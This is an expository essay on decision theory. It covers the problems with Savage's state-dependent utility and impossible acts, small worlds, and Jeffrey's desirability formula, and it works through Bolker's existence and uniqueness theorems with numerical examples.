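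Repairing the table takes a lot of detail. To make each outcome equally good in every state, she would have to specify everything that affects what an income is worth to her, including her state of mind and the help she can expect from friends, family, charities and the government. To remove the moral hazard, she would need states that describe the genetic, environmental and historical causes of her health, so that buying a policy could not change the probabilities of the states.

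These repairs also interfere with each other. She can easily predict the outcome "reduced income, insurance pays out" because it is vague. If she adds whether her sister will look after her, the states must also specify what her sister will do to keep the outcomes definite. But her sister may be less willing to help someone who is insured. In that case the new states depend on the choice of act, and she has to divide them again.

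### Lemonade in hot weather

Including the state in the description of the outcome seems a simpler way to secure state-independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of someone choosing between lemonade and cocoa for the weekend. Lemonade is better in hot weather than in cold, so the outcome has to be "I drink lemonade in hot weather" rather than just "I drink lemonade". But the rectangular field assumption then requires some act to yield this outcome when the weather is cold.

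With two states and two drinks there are now four outcomes, and so 16 acts. Only four of these acts are free of contradiction. None of the four is a constant act, because a constant act would have to yield an outcome such as "lemonade in hot weather" in both kinds of weather. This is awkward for Savage, who uses constant acts to define preferences between outcomes. With three kinds of weather the theory needs 216 acts, of which only eight are possible. A smaller share of Savage's acts make sense when the agent describes her outcomes more carefully.

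The game theorist Robert Aumann raised an objection of this sort in a letter to Savage in 1971. Bradley illustrates it with someone who prefers £100 to a case of wine, but would prefer the wine if inflation were high. Savage replied to Aumann that "a consequence is in the last analysis an experience". He seems to have thought that an experience is equally good whatever causes it. Bradley is unconvinced, since he would usually rather be amused than sad, but not if a close friend had just died.

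Savage also compared the impossible acts to "construction lines in geometry", which a geometer may add to a triangle to prove something about it. He thought we can tell whether an act would be attractive even if it isn't available. This is a reasonable answer when the act would only take a miracle, like a six-egg omelette made with a rotten egg. It is less convincing for the life insurance policy that Bradley discusses. Being paid while alive is different from being paid while dead, so the outcome has to be something like "paid and dead", and the buyer must rank acts that yield this outcome in states where he is alive. Even if the buyer could do this, Bradley sees no reason why rationality should require him to rank "paid and alive" against "paid and dead" in the same way whether he is alive or dead.

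According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, some philosophers, including James Joyce, consider nonsensical acts the main problem with Savage's result. James Dreier argued in 1996 that they are not such an important issue. A simple argument supports Dreier's conclusion. If an agent already knows how good lemonade is in hot weather and how probable cold weather is, she can put those numbers into the formula for an impossible act and rank it without imagining it, and this does no harm to her real decisions.

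But Savage's theorem is supposed to derive her probabilities and utilities from her ranking of acts. If she needs those numbers before she can rank an impossible act, we learn nothing new about her beliefs or desires from how she ranks it. The defence therefore works if we only want a consistent way to extend her preferences, but not if we hope to use them to measure her beliefs and desires.

Gaifman and Liu remove more of the objection. They accept idealising the agent by giving her unlimited powers of logic, but not by requiring her to take impossibilities as seriously as everyday prospects. In one of their examples, a traveller chooses to fly to a nearby city, but the flight is cancelled. Savage's constant acts require her to evaluate arriving by plane even in that state. Their own proof, which needs only two constant acts, avoids this requirement.

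In the weather example, the two constant acts might yield a pound and nothing. The possible outcomes in hot weather would then be a pound, nothing, lemonade in hot weather and cocoa in hot weather, with four corresponding outcomes in cold weather. This again gives 16 acts, but none is self-contradictory.

Some of Gaifman and Liu's acts are still impossible to carry out. Combining two acts can produce "take the bus if the traffic is light and walk if it is heavy", which someone can't follow if she can't find out about the traffic before she leaves. But she can understand this act and say whether she would want it, so Savage's comparison with construction lines seems fair here. A harder requirement is that the outcomes of the two constant acts be possible, and equally good, in every state. It isn't obvious what those outcomes could be for someone buying life insurance.

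### Small worlds

Savage had a different answer to the complaint that nobody can describe outcomes in enough detail. He distinguished the grand world, whose states and outcomes include everything that matters to the agent, from small worlds, which leave most of it out. His theory is strictly about the grand world, where a person's only decision is how to live her whole life, but in practice she works with small worlds.

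In *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), Savage's son quotes the two proverbs his father used to introduce this issue. "Look before you leap" stands for Savage's view, and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it" for the opposing one. But Savage conceded that nobody could plan even a picnic by considering every possibility first, and that we have to confine our attention to worlds small enough to survey. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017), Binmore points out that Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply his theory outside a small world, and complains that many of Savage's followers treat the theory as the rational way to make every choice.

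Savage's example of a small world is a man choosing between buying a sedan, buying a convertible and keeping his thousand dollars. Each option counts as a certain outcome in the small world but is an uncertain prospect in the grand world. How much he will enjoy a convertible, for example, depends on whether he gets a long holiday somewhere warm, and he may regret buying either car if someone in his family falls ill.

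Describing outcomes too coarsely can distort the probabilities. Suppose a woman thinks she has a 1/3 chance of moving south next year. A convertible is worth 2 units of utility to her if she moves and 1 if she stays, and having no car is worth 0 either way. We describe her small world using only the outcomes "car" and "no car", and ask whether she would rather win the car if she moves or if she stays. The first bet is worth 1/3 × 2 = 2/3, and the second 2/3 × 1 = 2/3. Since she is indifferent, Savage's method assigns moving a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/3. Her bets on the car still satisfy his axioms, even if we add enough coin tosses to satisfy P6.

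Savage was aware of this possibility. He called a small world a microcosm only if its probabilities and utilities agree with those of the grand world, and he recognised that a small world could satisfy all his postulates without being a microcosm. He thought the danger was remote, but he was troubled that he could not find a practical way to detect it.

Bradley says that a small-world model is trustworthy only if the value of its outcomes does not depend on its states and its states do not depend on the agent's acts. In our example, having the car would have to be an equally large improvement whether or not she moves. The small world must therefore meet the same demands as the grand world, and to check whether her table meets them, she has to think about the details she left out to keep it small.

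Other work suggests that an agent can't take the adequacy of a small world for granted. *Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations* (1992) argues that even if Savage's axioms make it rational to maximise expected utility when a model includes every uncertainty, they don't imply that this is best in a small world. Quiggin (2008) finds that agents who gradually become aware of new possibilities can follow a consistent strategy if their beliefs and preferences keep what they are aware of suitably separate from what they are unaware of. However, an agent who has never thought of a possibility would find it hard to check whether this condition holds.

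### One set of preferences, many probabilities

Even if the agent could describe the grand world in full, the trouble with probabilities would remain, because Savage's axioms do not guarantee that an outcome has the same utility in every state. Baccelli (2019) explains why in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*.

Suppose that Savage's theorem assigns someone a probability of 1/2 for good health, 1/2 for poor health, and a utility function *u* for income. We could instead say that her probability of good health is 2/3, and that money matters less to her when she is well, so that its utility is 3*u*/4 in good health and 3*u*/2 in poor health. If an act yields *x* in good health and *y* in poor health, the two descriptions give it the same expected utility:

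½*u*(*x*) + ½*u*(*y*) = ⅔ × ¾*u*(*x*) + ⅓ × 1½*u*(*y*)

Since this holds for every *x* and *y*, she would make the same choices under either description. The same method works for any probabilities that are above 0 for every state she considers possible. We divide each state's original probability by its new one and multiply the utilities in that state by the result. Here the multipliers are (1/2)/(2/3) = 3/4 and (1/2)/(1/3) = 3/2.

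P3 and P4 don't rule this out. P3 requires only that she rank outcomes in the same order in every state, and multiplying all the utilities in a state by a positive number preserves their order. P4 requires that the size of a prize not affect which event she would rather stake it on. That also holds, because the value of a bet depends on the probability multiplied by the utility, and since 2/3 × 3/4 equals 1/3 × 3/2, the two bets are equally valuable whatever the prize. The two axioms do exclude some state-dependent utilities, such as those on which she prefers £100 to a case of wine in one state and the wine to £100 in another.

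Savage's uniqueness result is correct but weaker than it seems. He proved that only one probability function fits the agent's preferences if her utilities are the same in every state. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* describes this as an implicit assumption that constant acts have constant utility. An act that pays £100 in every state is constant in pounds, but we can't tell from her preferences whether it is also constant in value.

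Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane made this point in 1990 with an example about currencies, which Baccelli adapts. Suppose a pound buys one dollar in the first of two states and two dollars in the second, and an agent values small sums in proportion to what they buy in pounds. She doesn't mind which state a one-pound prize depends on. If we treat pounds as constant, her probability for each state is 1/2. Now suppose we offer her prizes in dollars. A dollar is worth a pound in the first state but only 50 pence in the second, so she is indifferent between winning one dollar in the first state and two dollars in the second. If we treat dollars as constant, her probability for the first state is 2/3. Her preferences satisfy Savage's axioms in either currency.

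If we only want to advise her on which act to choose, we needn't decide between these probabilities, because we would always recommend the same acts whichever we used. We do need to decide between them to find out what she believes, perhaps to compare her opinion about her health with her doctor's. The problem threatens Savage's hope that preferences would provide a foundation for the personal probabilities used in statistics.

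Earlier methods don't avoid this problem either. An agent who passes Ramsey's test for a degree of belief of 1/2 might think an even number of pebbles twice as likely as an odd one, but value every prize half as much when the number is even. Ramsey excludes this by assuming that the pebbles don't matter to her, but Baccelli thinks that amounts to assuming the problem is already solved. Gaifman and Liu's two constant acts don't help, because their method also requires each of the two prizes to have the same value in every state.

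### Theories that let utility vary

The economist Edi Karni and others have developed theories that allow the utility of an outcome to depend on the state. The expected utility of an act *f* is then

P(s₁)*u*(*f*(s₁), s₁) + P(s₂)*u*(*f*(s₂), s₂) + …

where *f*(s₁) is the outcome of *f* in state s₁, and *u*(*f*(s₁), s₁) is how good that outcome is in that state. The buyer of health insurance can now leave her table as it was, with incomes as outcomes, and give each pound a higher or lower value in poor health. She no longer needs outcomes like "£28,000 and ill", so she doesn't have to consider receiving them in good health. This removes the conflict between state-independence and the rectangular field assumption. It doesn't remove the moral hazard, and it makes the problem of finding her probabilities explicit, because her preferences among acts now fit many combinations of probabilities and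 utilities.

We need more evidence to choose between them. We could ask her what she believes, as Karni and David Schmeidler have proposed. Economists who want to learn about beliefs only from choices see this as giving up on that goal.

Jacques Drèze found another solution in 1961, which uses the moral hazard that Savage had to exclude. Suppose that our agent's chance of good health is 1/2 if she is insured, and 3/4 if she is uninsured and therefore more careful. We can no longer multiply her utilities by 3/4 in good health and 3/2 in poor health. When she is insured, her probabilities would have to become 2/3 and 1/3, as before, but when she is uninsured, they would have to become (3/4)/(3/4) = 1 and (1/4)/(3/2) = 1/6, which add up to more than 1. The only multipliers that work in both cases are 1 and 1, so her original probabilities are the only ones that fit.

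Baccelli proves a general version of this result. The agent must be able to influence the states in enough ways to produce at least as many independent patterns of probability as there are states. The result also assumes that influencing the states either doesn't lower her utility or always lowers it by the same amount, and that the value of an outcome in a given state doesn't depend on which act produced it. Baccelli shows that the same reasoning can identify the beliefs of some agents who have no influence over the states, but only if they don't maximise expected utility. This excludes Savage's own agents, who do maximise expected utility and whose acts never affect the probabilities. Moral hazard may therefore reveal someone's beliefs about her health, which she can influence, but not her beliefs about the weather.

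## How does Jeffrey value a proposition without lotteries or acts?

Savage's impossible acts arise because he separates states from outcomes and lets an act assign any outcome to any state. Jeffrey removes this separation in *The Logic of Decision* (1965) by making propositions the objects of both belief and desire. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "it will rain tomorrow". An agent can think it more or less probable and want it to be true more or less strongly. An act is a proposition that the agent can make true, such as "I take an umbrella".

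One reason for treating everything alike is that the same thing can be a state for one person and an outcome for another. Bradley gives the example of rain, which is a state for a farmer but an outcome for a shaman who knows a rain dance. People can also rank propositions they have no control over. Jeffrey points out in a later chapter, *Decision*, that you can prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one while knowing you can't affect the weather.

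Philosophers usually model a proposition as a set of possible worlds, where a possible world is a complete way things could be. "It will rain tomorrow" is the set of worlds where it rains tomorrow. "A and B" contains the worlds in both A and B, "A or B" contains the worlds in at least one, and "not A" contains the worlds outside A. Jeffrey's agent builds new prospects from old ones only with "and", "or" and "not".

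### The desirability formula

Most propositions could be true in several ways, some better than others. Jeffrey values a proposition at the average value of these ways, weighted by how probable each would be if the proposition were true. To calculate the desirability of p, we divide it into incompatible propositions p₁, p₂, and so on, which together cover every way p could be true. Then

Des(p) = Des(p₁) × P(p₁ given p) + Des(p₂) × P(p₂ given p) + …

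Here Des(p₁) is the desirability of p₁, and P(p₁ given p) is the agent's probability for p₁ on the assumption that p is true. Since p₁ is one of the ways for p to be true, P(p₁ given p) is the probability of p₁ divided by the probability of p.

Savage's examples of outcomes included a refreshing swim with friends. Broome objects that even this is uncertain in value, because the swimmer might get cramp, and if she gets cramp she might drown. To add numbers, suppose she thinks she has a 10% chance of cramp if she swims, and a 1% chance of drowning if she swims and gets cramp. She is sure she won't drown otherwise. A swim without cramp has a desirability of 10, a swim with a cramp that she survives has 0, and drowning has −2,000. Then

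Des(swim with cramp) = 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × (−2,000) = −20

Des(swim) = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7

We could also divide the swim into all three possibilities at once. Their probabilities, given that she swims, are 0.9, 0.099 and 0.001, and the average is 9 + 0 − 2 = 7 again.

We can also divide the possibilities by water temperature instead of by cramp. Suppose the water will be warm with probability 0.8 and cold with probability 0.2, and the temperature matters to her only because it changes her chance of cramp, which is 5% in warm water and 30% in cold. A warm swim then has a desirability of 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−20) = 8.5, and a cold one has 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1. The weighted average is 0.8 × 8.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 7.

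Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, calls this property partition invariance. It holds because a proposition's desirability multiplied by its probability equals the sum of the same products for its parts, and grouping the terms of a sum differently doesn't change the total. Savage's formula lacks this property, and Joyce explains that it is sure to give the right answer only if the outcomes are so detailed that the act and the state together settle everything the agent cares about. Joyce thinks any reasonable theory of choice needs partition invariance because people only face small-world decisions.

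Jeffrey's formula lets the buyer of health insurance use one probability of illness for buying the policy and another for not buying it, so she doesn't have to look for states that her choice can't affect. If money is worth less to her when she is ill, she can lower the desirability of "I am insured and ill" without imagining being insured and ill while in good health. However, the formula doesn't distinguish between an act that would cause the illness and one that would merely be a sign of it, which matters when she uses desirability to choose.

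### No final outcomes

In Savage's theory, outcomes have their own utilities, from which we calculate the expected utilities of acts. Jeffrey's formula doesn't need this starting point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the ways a proposition could be true are themselves uncertain prospects, which we can value by dividing them again. For example, we can divide the prospect of a cramp by whether it comes near the shore or far out, and by whether a friend notices.

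Bolker's axioms require that the agent can divide every proposition she ranks into smaller ones, so she never ranks a single complete possible world. A coin toss is enough to divide any proposition. For example, "I swim" divides into "I swim and the coin lands heads" and "I swim and the coin lands tails". Worlds would still be a natural place to stop dividing, since they leave nothing uncertain. Broome finds them plausible candidates for outcomes, and Jeffrey himself defines desirability in *Decision* as an average of the utilities of worlds.

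The formula is better understood as a test of consistency than as a procedure for working out values from the bottom up, so it is not a serious problem that every desirability depends on others. The swimmer may be more confident that the swim is worth 7 than about how bad drowning would be. If her judgements don't fit the formula, at least one of them has to change, but the formula doesn't determine which. Partition invariance therefore doesn't protect against oversight. Someone who has never thought about cramp may value the swim at 10, and she will find the mistake only when she divides the swim into cases.

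Because the theory has no final outcomes, what she wants also always depends partly on what she believes. If she learns that the water is cold, the value of the swim falls from 7 to 1 although her tastes haven't changed. Broome applies this to the ex post approach in welfare economics. Under that approach, a government should respect people's preferences about outcomes but not always their preferences about uncertain prospects, because those also reflect their beliefs about probabilities. The approach needs outcomes whose value doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs, and the Bolker–Jeffrey theory contains none. Broome considers this a strong objection to the approach but not necessarily a conclusive one, since complete worlds might serve as such outcomes.

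### Good news and bad news

On Joyce's reading of Jeffrey, an agent prefers one proposition to another if she would rather learn that it is true. This suggests 0 as the natural desirability for a proposition that is certain to be true, such as "It will rain tomorrow or it won't", because learning it is no news. Its desirability is also the average over everything that might happen, weighted by her probabilities, so a positive number marks news that is better than she expected and a negative number marks news that is worse. In *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, Bradley (2006) makes this zero an axiom, to match the axiom that gives such a proposition a probability of 1, and notes that Jeffrey usually adopts it only as a convention about the scale.

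With this zero, the formula implies that

P(p) × Des(p) + P(not p) × Des(not p) = 0

so if p is good news, "not p" is bad news. Suppose the swimmer thinks there is a 30% chance that the trip to the beach will go ahead. Since the swim has a desirability of 7, having no swim must have −3, because 0.3 × 7 = 0.7 × 3. If she later thinks the trip 90% likely, and nothing else changes, the swim falls to 1 and no swim falls to −9. The gap is still 10. She expects to enjoy the swim just as much, but hearing that it will happen is now less of a surprise.

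An agent who prefers p to q need not prefer "not q" to "not p". Jeffrey shows this in *Decision* with the slogan "death before dishonour". He imagines someone who intends to die if dishonoured, and so thinks it very unlikely that he will live with dishonour. Jeffrey doesn't set the desirability of the certain proposition to zero here, but this doesn't change the ranking.

| | Probability | Desirability |
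|---|---|---|
| Dead and dishonoured | 0.33 | 0 |
| Dead and not dishonoured | 0.33 | 1 |
| Alive and dishonoured | 0.01 | −100 |
| Alive and not dishonoured | 0.33 | 10 |

He prefers death, which has a desirability of 0.5, to dishonour, which has about −2.9. Yet he also prefers being alive, at about 6.8, to not being dishonoured, at 5.5, because if he is alive he almost certainly has his honour too, but if he is not dishonoured there is still an even chance that he is dead.

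### "Or" instead of gambles

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, the mountaineer has to imagine a coin toss that controls the weather. Jeffrey's agent keeps her actual beliefs about what causes what, and Broome reports that Jeffrey considered this his own theory's main advantage.

Suppose the mountaineer thinks a clear sky 60% likely, cloud 20% and a storm 20%, with desirabilities of 10, −10 and −20. Jeffrey's theory requires her to value "clear or stormy". Its desirability is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × (−20) = 2.5, because a clear sky is three times as probable as a storm, given that one of the two is true. She only has to consider what she would think of the day if she learned that it wouldn't be cloudy.

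When von Neumann and Morgenstern mix two prizes, they can choose any odds. Savage can attach the clear sky to heads and the storm to tails, or attach them to any other events. Jeffrey joins them with "or" and can't choose the odds, because the mountaineer's own beliefs fix them. A proposition is therefore rather like a lottery in which the agent supplies the odds. In *Decision*, Jeffrey describes each proposition as corresponding to a probability distribution of the kind von Neumann and Morgenstern used, namely the agent's own probabilities given that the proposition is true.

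She can even value an equal mixture of clear sky and storm without imagining a coin toss that determines the weather. Consider the proposition "either the sky is clear and this die lands on 1 or 2, or there is a storm". If she thinks the die and the weather are independent, the clear part has a probability of 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2, the same as the storm. If she also doesn't care how the die lands, the proposition has a desirability of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) = −5, the same as an even lottery between the two.

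But we know that this mixture is even only because we already know how probable she thinks a clear sky and a storm are. A lottery has stated odds, so we can use it to measure how much she wants something. Without lotteries, it is harder to recover an agent's probabilities and desirabilities from her preferences, which often don't fully determine the probabilities. The theory also isn't entirely free of gambles. Bolker (1998), in *The Logic of Decision*, a talk that shares its title with Jeffrey's book, calls one of the theory's axioms a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles". Jeffrey's objection is therefore stronger against asking people to suppose false causal links than against using chance to compare values.

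Giving up arbitrary gambles also removes Savage's reason for requiring utility to be bounded. Broome points out that nobody can construct a St Petersburg act in Jeffrey's theory, because nobody can choose the probabilities of the prizes. Desirabilities can therefore be unbounded, as long as the agent thinks the best and worst prospects are improbable enough.

### The agent's own acts and what she thinks impossible

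Savage's agent assigns probabilities to states, but "I will buy insurance" is not a state, so she assigns it no probability. In *Decision*, Jeffrey calls his approach naturalistic because it places the agent's choices in the same space of possibilities as the rest of nature.

Some people who study artificial agents have turned this into a general argument for Jeffrey's framework. An artificial agent, like a person, is part of the world it reasons about. They conclude that a theory should cover every proposition an agent can consider, including those about her own acts and opinions, and leave out whatever she thinks impossible. Jeffrey's theory seems to meet both requirements, while Savage's meets neither.

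Someone thinking of joining a gym should ask how likely she is to go, and Savage could accommodate this by treating her future visits as outside her present control. But his theory leaves out her probability for the act she is choosing now. It is less obvious that she needs this probability, or even that she can have it while she deliberates. The Stanford Encyclopedia remarks that Jeffrey's agent assesses her own options as if from a third-person perspective, which is arguably a weakness, though perhaps a harmless one. Jeffrey's formula also doesn't distinguish what she can do from what merely happens. It gives both "I swim" and "it rains" desirabilities, and we have to add separately that only the swim is up to her.

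If she always knows her own probabilities, she also can't have one for every proposition about herself. An example is the proposition "I give this very proposition a probability below 1/2". If she gives it less than 1/2, she knows it is true and should be certain of it. If she gives it 1/2 or more, she knows it is false and should give it 0. No probability works, so a theory that uses ordinary probabilities can't cover every proposition such an agent might consider.

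Leaving out the impossible has clearer benefits. "I drink lemonade in hot weather, and it is cold" is true in no possible world, so Jeffrey's agent never has to rank it. His theory ranks only propositions she gives a probability above 0. The formula needs this restriction because it divides by the probability of p. Bolker defends the restriction by arguing that an agent can ignore anything she gives probability 0. Broome accepts that this may be all right for one person, but comparing several people's preferences over the same propositions requires them all to agree about which have probability 0.

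The restriction also excludes some propositions that are possible. If tomorrow's highest temperature could be any number in a range, each exact number may have probability 0, although one of them will turn out to be right. This matters little, because the agent can rank narrow ranges instead. A more serious limitation is that she can't rank propositions she is certain are false. Someone may wish that a dead friend were alive, and we understand this preference, but Jeffrey's theory can't represent it if she is certain that the friend is dead.

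The two requirements can conflict. If the agent is certain that she won't steal, "I steal" drops out of her ranking, and we can no longer explain her honesty by saying that she ranks stealing below her other options. Jeffrey could reply that she shouldn't be completely certain, because people sometimes revise their decisions or bungle what they attempt, as he notes in *Decision*. A tiny probability is enough to put stealing back in her ranking. But it would be much stranger to require her to keep some doubt about her friend's death just so that she can wish it hadn't happened.

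## What does Bolker's theorem prove, and why does it leave probabilities open?

Bolker's theorem shows that an agent's preferences are enough to assign her probabilities and desirabilities, without lotteries or Savage's acts, if she ranks enough propositions and her ranking obeys a few axioms. But usually many different sets of probabilities and desirabilities fit the same ranking, and these sets can differ even on which of two propositions she thinks more probable.

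Bolker recalls in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* that he started out hoping to prove theorems about a structure used in quantum mechanics, and that he never came close. He published the central result in a pure mathematics paper, *Functions resembling quotients of measures* (1966), and interpreted it for Jeffrey's theory in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967). Jeffrey acknowledged in *Axiomatizing the logic of decision* (1978) that the theorem came before *The Logic of Decision* and made the book possible.

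### The propositions she has to rank

The theorem applies to an agent who ranks the propositions in a complete, atomless Boolean algebra. A Boolean algebra is a collection of propositions that contains everything the agent can build from them with "and", "or" and "not". It is complete if, for any set of its propositions, even an infinite one, it also contains the proposition that at least one of them is true. It is atomless if she can divide every proposition she ranks into smaller ones.

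For example, suppose a pointer spins and stops somewhere on a dial, and each proposition locates it in some region. We can join regions, take the part of the dial outside a region, and cut any region in two, so there is no smallest region. To exclude single points, we treat two regions as the same if they differ only by points with zero total length.

Bolker's theorem requires the agent to rank every proposition in the algebra except the impossible one. This is an infinite task, as it was for Savage's agent, and someone could obey Jeffrey's formula while ranking only a few propositions. But Bolker's agent doesn't have to rank Savage's impossible acts, and Joyce, in *Evidential Decision Theory*, says that Bolker's theorem has almost none of the defects of Savage's.

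### Averaging and continuity

Her ranking must be complete and transitive, as in the other theories, and also continuous. Take a series of propositions in which each implies the next, such as "it rains within one day", "it rains within two days", and so on. Let p be the proposition that at least one of them is true (here, that it rains eventually). If she ranks p strictly between q and r, then every proposition far enough along the series must also rank between q and r. The same must hold for a series of ever narrower propositions and the proposition that they are all true. Continuity stops a sufficiently remote possibility, however good or bad, from suddenly changing her ranking.

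The theory's most characteristic axiom is averaging. If p and q are incompatible and the agent prefers p to q, she must rank "p or q" strictly between them. If she is indifferent between p and q, she must be indifferent between each of them and "p or q". A mountaineer who prefers a clear sky to a storm should therefore rank "clear or stormy" between the two. Bradley's rationale is that a prospect will at worst come true in the least preferred way and at best in the most preferred way, so it can't be worse than the first or better than the second.

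Enjoying suspense is not a counterexample, because it is a preference about one's own knowledge. Halfway through a detective story, a reader may prefer learning only that the murderer is the butler or the cook to learning which of them it is. She can rank "I know that it was the butler" separately from "it was the butler", and her love of suspense belongs in her ranking of the former.

Averaging resembles von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which also ranks a mixture of two prospects between them. Broome points out that independence is much stronger, because it applies to mixtures with any probabilities we choose, while the probabilities in "p or q" are always the agent's own. Averaging also does not directly conflict with Allais's choices.

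### Impartiality

The remaining axiom, impartiality, concerns a test of whether an agent thinks two equally good propositions are equally probable. Suppose the mountaineer thinks a storm from the north would be as bad as one from the west, and a clear sky better than either. We ask her to compare "a north storm or a clear sky" with "a west storm or a clear sky". If she thinks a north storm is less probable than a west one, she should prefer the proposition with the north storm, because a clear sky is then more probable given that the proposition is true. If she is indifferent, she must think the two storms are equally probable.

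Suppose each storm has a desirability of −20, a clear sky has a desirability of 10, and the probability of a clear sky is 0.6. If a north storm has a probability of 0.05 and a west storm 0.15, the desirability of "north storm or clear" is (−1 + 6)/0.65, or about 7.7, and that of "west storm or clear" is (−3 + 6)/0.75, or 4. If each storm has a probability of 0.1, both propositions have a desirability of about 5.7.

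Impartiality requires the test to have the same result whatever we use in place of the clear sky. More exactly, suppose p and q are incompatible and the agent is indifferent between them. Suppose also that she is indifferent between "p or r" and "q or r" for some r that is incompatible with both and not equally good. Then she must be indifferent between "p or s" and "q or s" for every s incompatible with both.

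P4 does the same for Savage's test, which attaches a prize to each event. But Savage's test can compare any two events, while Jeffrey's works only for propositions that the agent finds equally good, so it can't compare a clear sky with a storm if the agent prefers one to the other.

Impartiality is less obviously a requirement of reason than averaging is. Jeffrey admitted this, writing that "the axiom is there because we need it" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He justified it by the plausibility of the result he wanted to deduce from it. Broome also finds it unsatisfactory that we have to use expected utility to explain the axiom, when expected utility is supposed to follow from the axioms. He adds that Savage's P4 has the same problem, so this is no reason to prefer Savage's theory.

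The Stanford Encyclopedia offers an independent argument. Suppose p and q are equally good, and r is better than both. If an agent is indifferent between "p or r" and "q or r", then p and q must be equally probable, because otherwise she would prefer whichever proposition gave her the higher chance of r. And if p and q are equally probable, it can't matter which of them we join to some other proposition s.

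This argument assumes that equally good propositions can differ in no relevant way except their probability. Some attitudes to risk conflict with that. Imagine an agent who hates disappointment, and who values a prospect at the level where its possible gains above that level, weighted by probability, equal twice its possible shortfalls below it. She values an even chance of 2 or −1 at 0, because a gain of 2 balances twice a shortfall of 1. Now suppose these four propositions are incompatible:

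| Proposition | Probability | What it is worth |
|---|---|---|
| p | 0.15 | 0 for certain |
| q | 0.20 | 2 or −1, with equal chances |
| r | 0.30 | 2 for certain |
| s | 0.15 | −1 for certain |

She is indifferent between p and q. She also values both "p or r" and "q or r" at 1, so the test would count p and q as equally probable, although they aren't. But she values "p or s" at about −0.67 and "q or s" at −0.5, so she violates impartiality, even though her valuations always satisfy averaging. Broome is right that Bolker doesn't need the independence axiom, but impartiality partly replaces it by excluding agents like her.

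### The existence theorem

Bolker's existence theorem covers any agent whose ranking of a complete, atomless Boolean algebra is complete, transitive and continuous and satisfies averaging and impartiality. For her there is a probability function P, and another function v, such that she ranks p at least as high as q exactly when

v(p)/P(p) ≥ v(q)/P(q)

Both functions add up over incompatible propositions, so v(p or q) = v(p) + v(q) and P(p or q) = P(p) + P(q). Unlike P, v can be negative. We define the desirability of p as the quotient:

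Des(p) = v(p)/P(p)

The three functions are related in the same way as a town's total income, population and average income. If we combine two towns, we can add their total incomes and their populations, but to find the new average income we have to divide the new total by the new population. Here v(p), which is the desirability of p multiplied by its probability, corresponds to total income, probability to population, and desirability to average income. Broome regards v as just a convenient construction.

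Jeffrey's desirability formula follows immediately. If p and q are incompatible, then

Des(p or q) = [v(p) + v(q)] / P(p or q) = [P(p)Des(p) + P(q)Des(q)] / P(p or q)

P(p)/P(p or q) is the probability of p given that "p or q" is true, so the formula gives the average of Des(p) and Des(q), weighted by how probable each is if one of them is true. Conversely, anyone who ranks propositions by this formula and gives each of them a probability above 0 satisfies averaging and impartiality.

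According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's notes, there doesn't seem to be a student-friendly introduction to Bolker's proof. But Bolker describes its central idea in terms of a score. For any level of desirability x, the score of p is

xP(p) − v(p)

The score of p at level x is 0 if the desirability of p is x, negative if p is better than that, and positive if p is worse. If p and q are incompatible, the score of "p or q" at any level is the sum of their scores at that level. Each proposition's score rises with x and equals 0 at only one level.

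Bolker proved that averaging and some continuity assumptions guarantee the existence of scores with these properties. The agent who hates disappointment also has such scores. Her score for a proposition is twice its possible shortfalls below x, minus its possible gains above x, with both weighted by probability. However, no choice of P and v puts her scores in the form xP(p) − v(p). Bolker showed that this form is available exactly when the ranking is impartial. He also wondered whether weaker assumptions might yield an interesting decision theory, and invited decision theorists to look for one.

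### The uniqueness theorem

We saw that von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities are unique once we choose a zero and a unit, and that Savage's theorem also gives each agent a single probability function. Bolker's uniqueness theorem allows more freedom. If we give the certain proposition a desirability of 0, then P′ and Des′ represent the same preferences as P and Des exactly when there are numbers a and c such that

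P′(p) = P(p) + c v(p)

Des′(p) = a Des(p) / (c Des(p) + 1)

where a is positive and c Des(p) + 1 is positive for every p that the agent ranks. If c = 0, the probabilities stay the same and the desirabilities only change their unit. Any other permitted value of c changes the probabilities as well.

Suppose an applicant is waiting for a letter that will offer her a job, put her on a waiting list or reject her. Suppose also that these have probabilities of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50, and desirabilities of 2, 0 and −1. Multiplying gives v = 0.5 for the job, 0 for the waiting list and −0.5 for rejection. These add up to 0, as they must if the certain proposition has a desirability of 0. Now let a = 1 and c = 0.4. The new probability of the job is 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.45, and its new desirability is 2/(0.4 × 2 + 1), or about 1.11. With three possible letters there are seven propositions to rank, listed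 here from best to worst:

| Proposition | P | Des | P′ | Des′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job | 0.25 | 2 | 0.45 | 1.11 |
| Job or waiting list | 0.50 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Waiting list | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Job or rejection | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Job, waiting list or rejection | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Waiting list or rejection | 0.75 | −0.67 | 0.55 | −0.91 |
| Rejection | 0.50 | −1 | 0.30 | −1.67 |

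Both sets of numbers give the same ranking, including the three-way tie in the middle. But rejection is twice as probable as the job under the original numbers and less probable than the job under the new ones. We can't tell from this ranking whether she is a pessimist who badly wants the job or an optimist who dreads rejection.

Choosing a unit for desirability doesn't determine the other desirabilities. If we let a = 1.8 instead, the job keeps its desirability of 2, but rejection falls from −1 to −3. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, fixing two utilities determines all the others.

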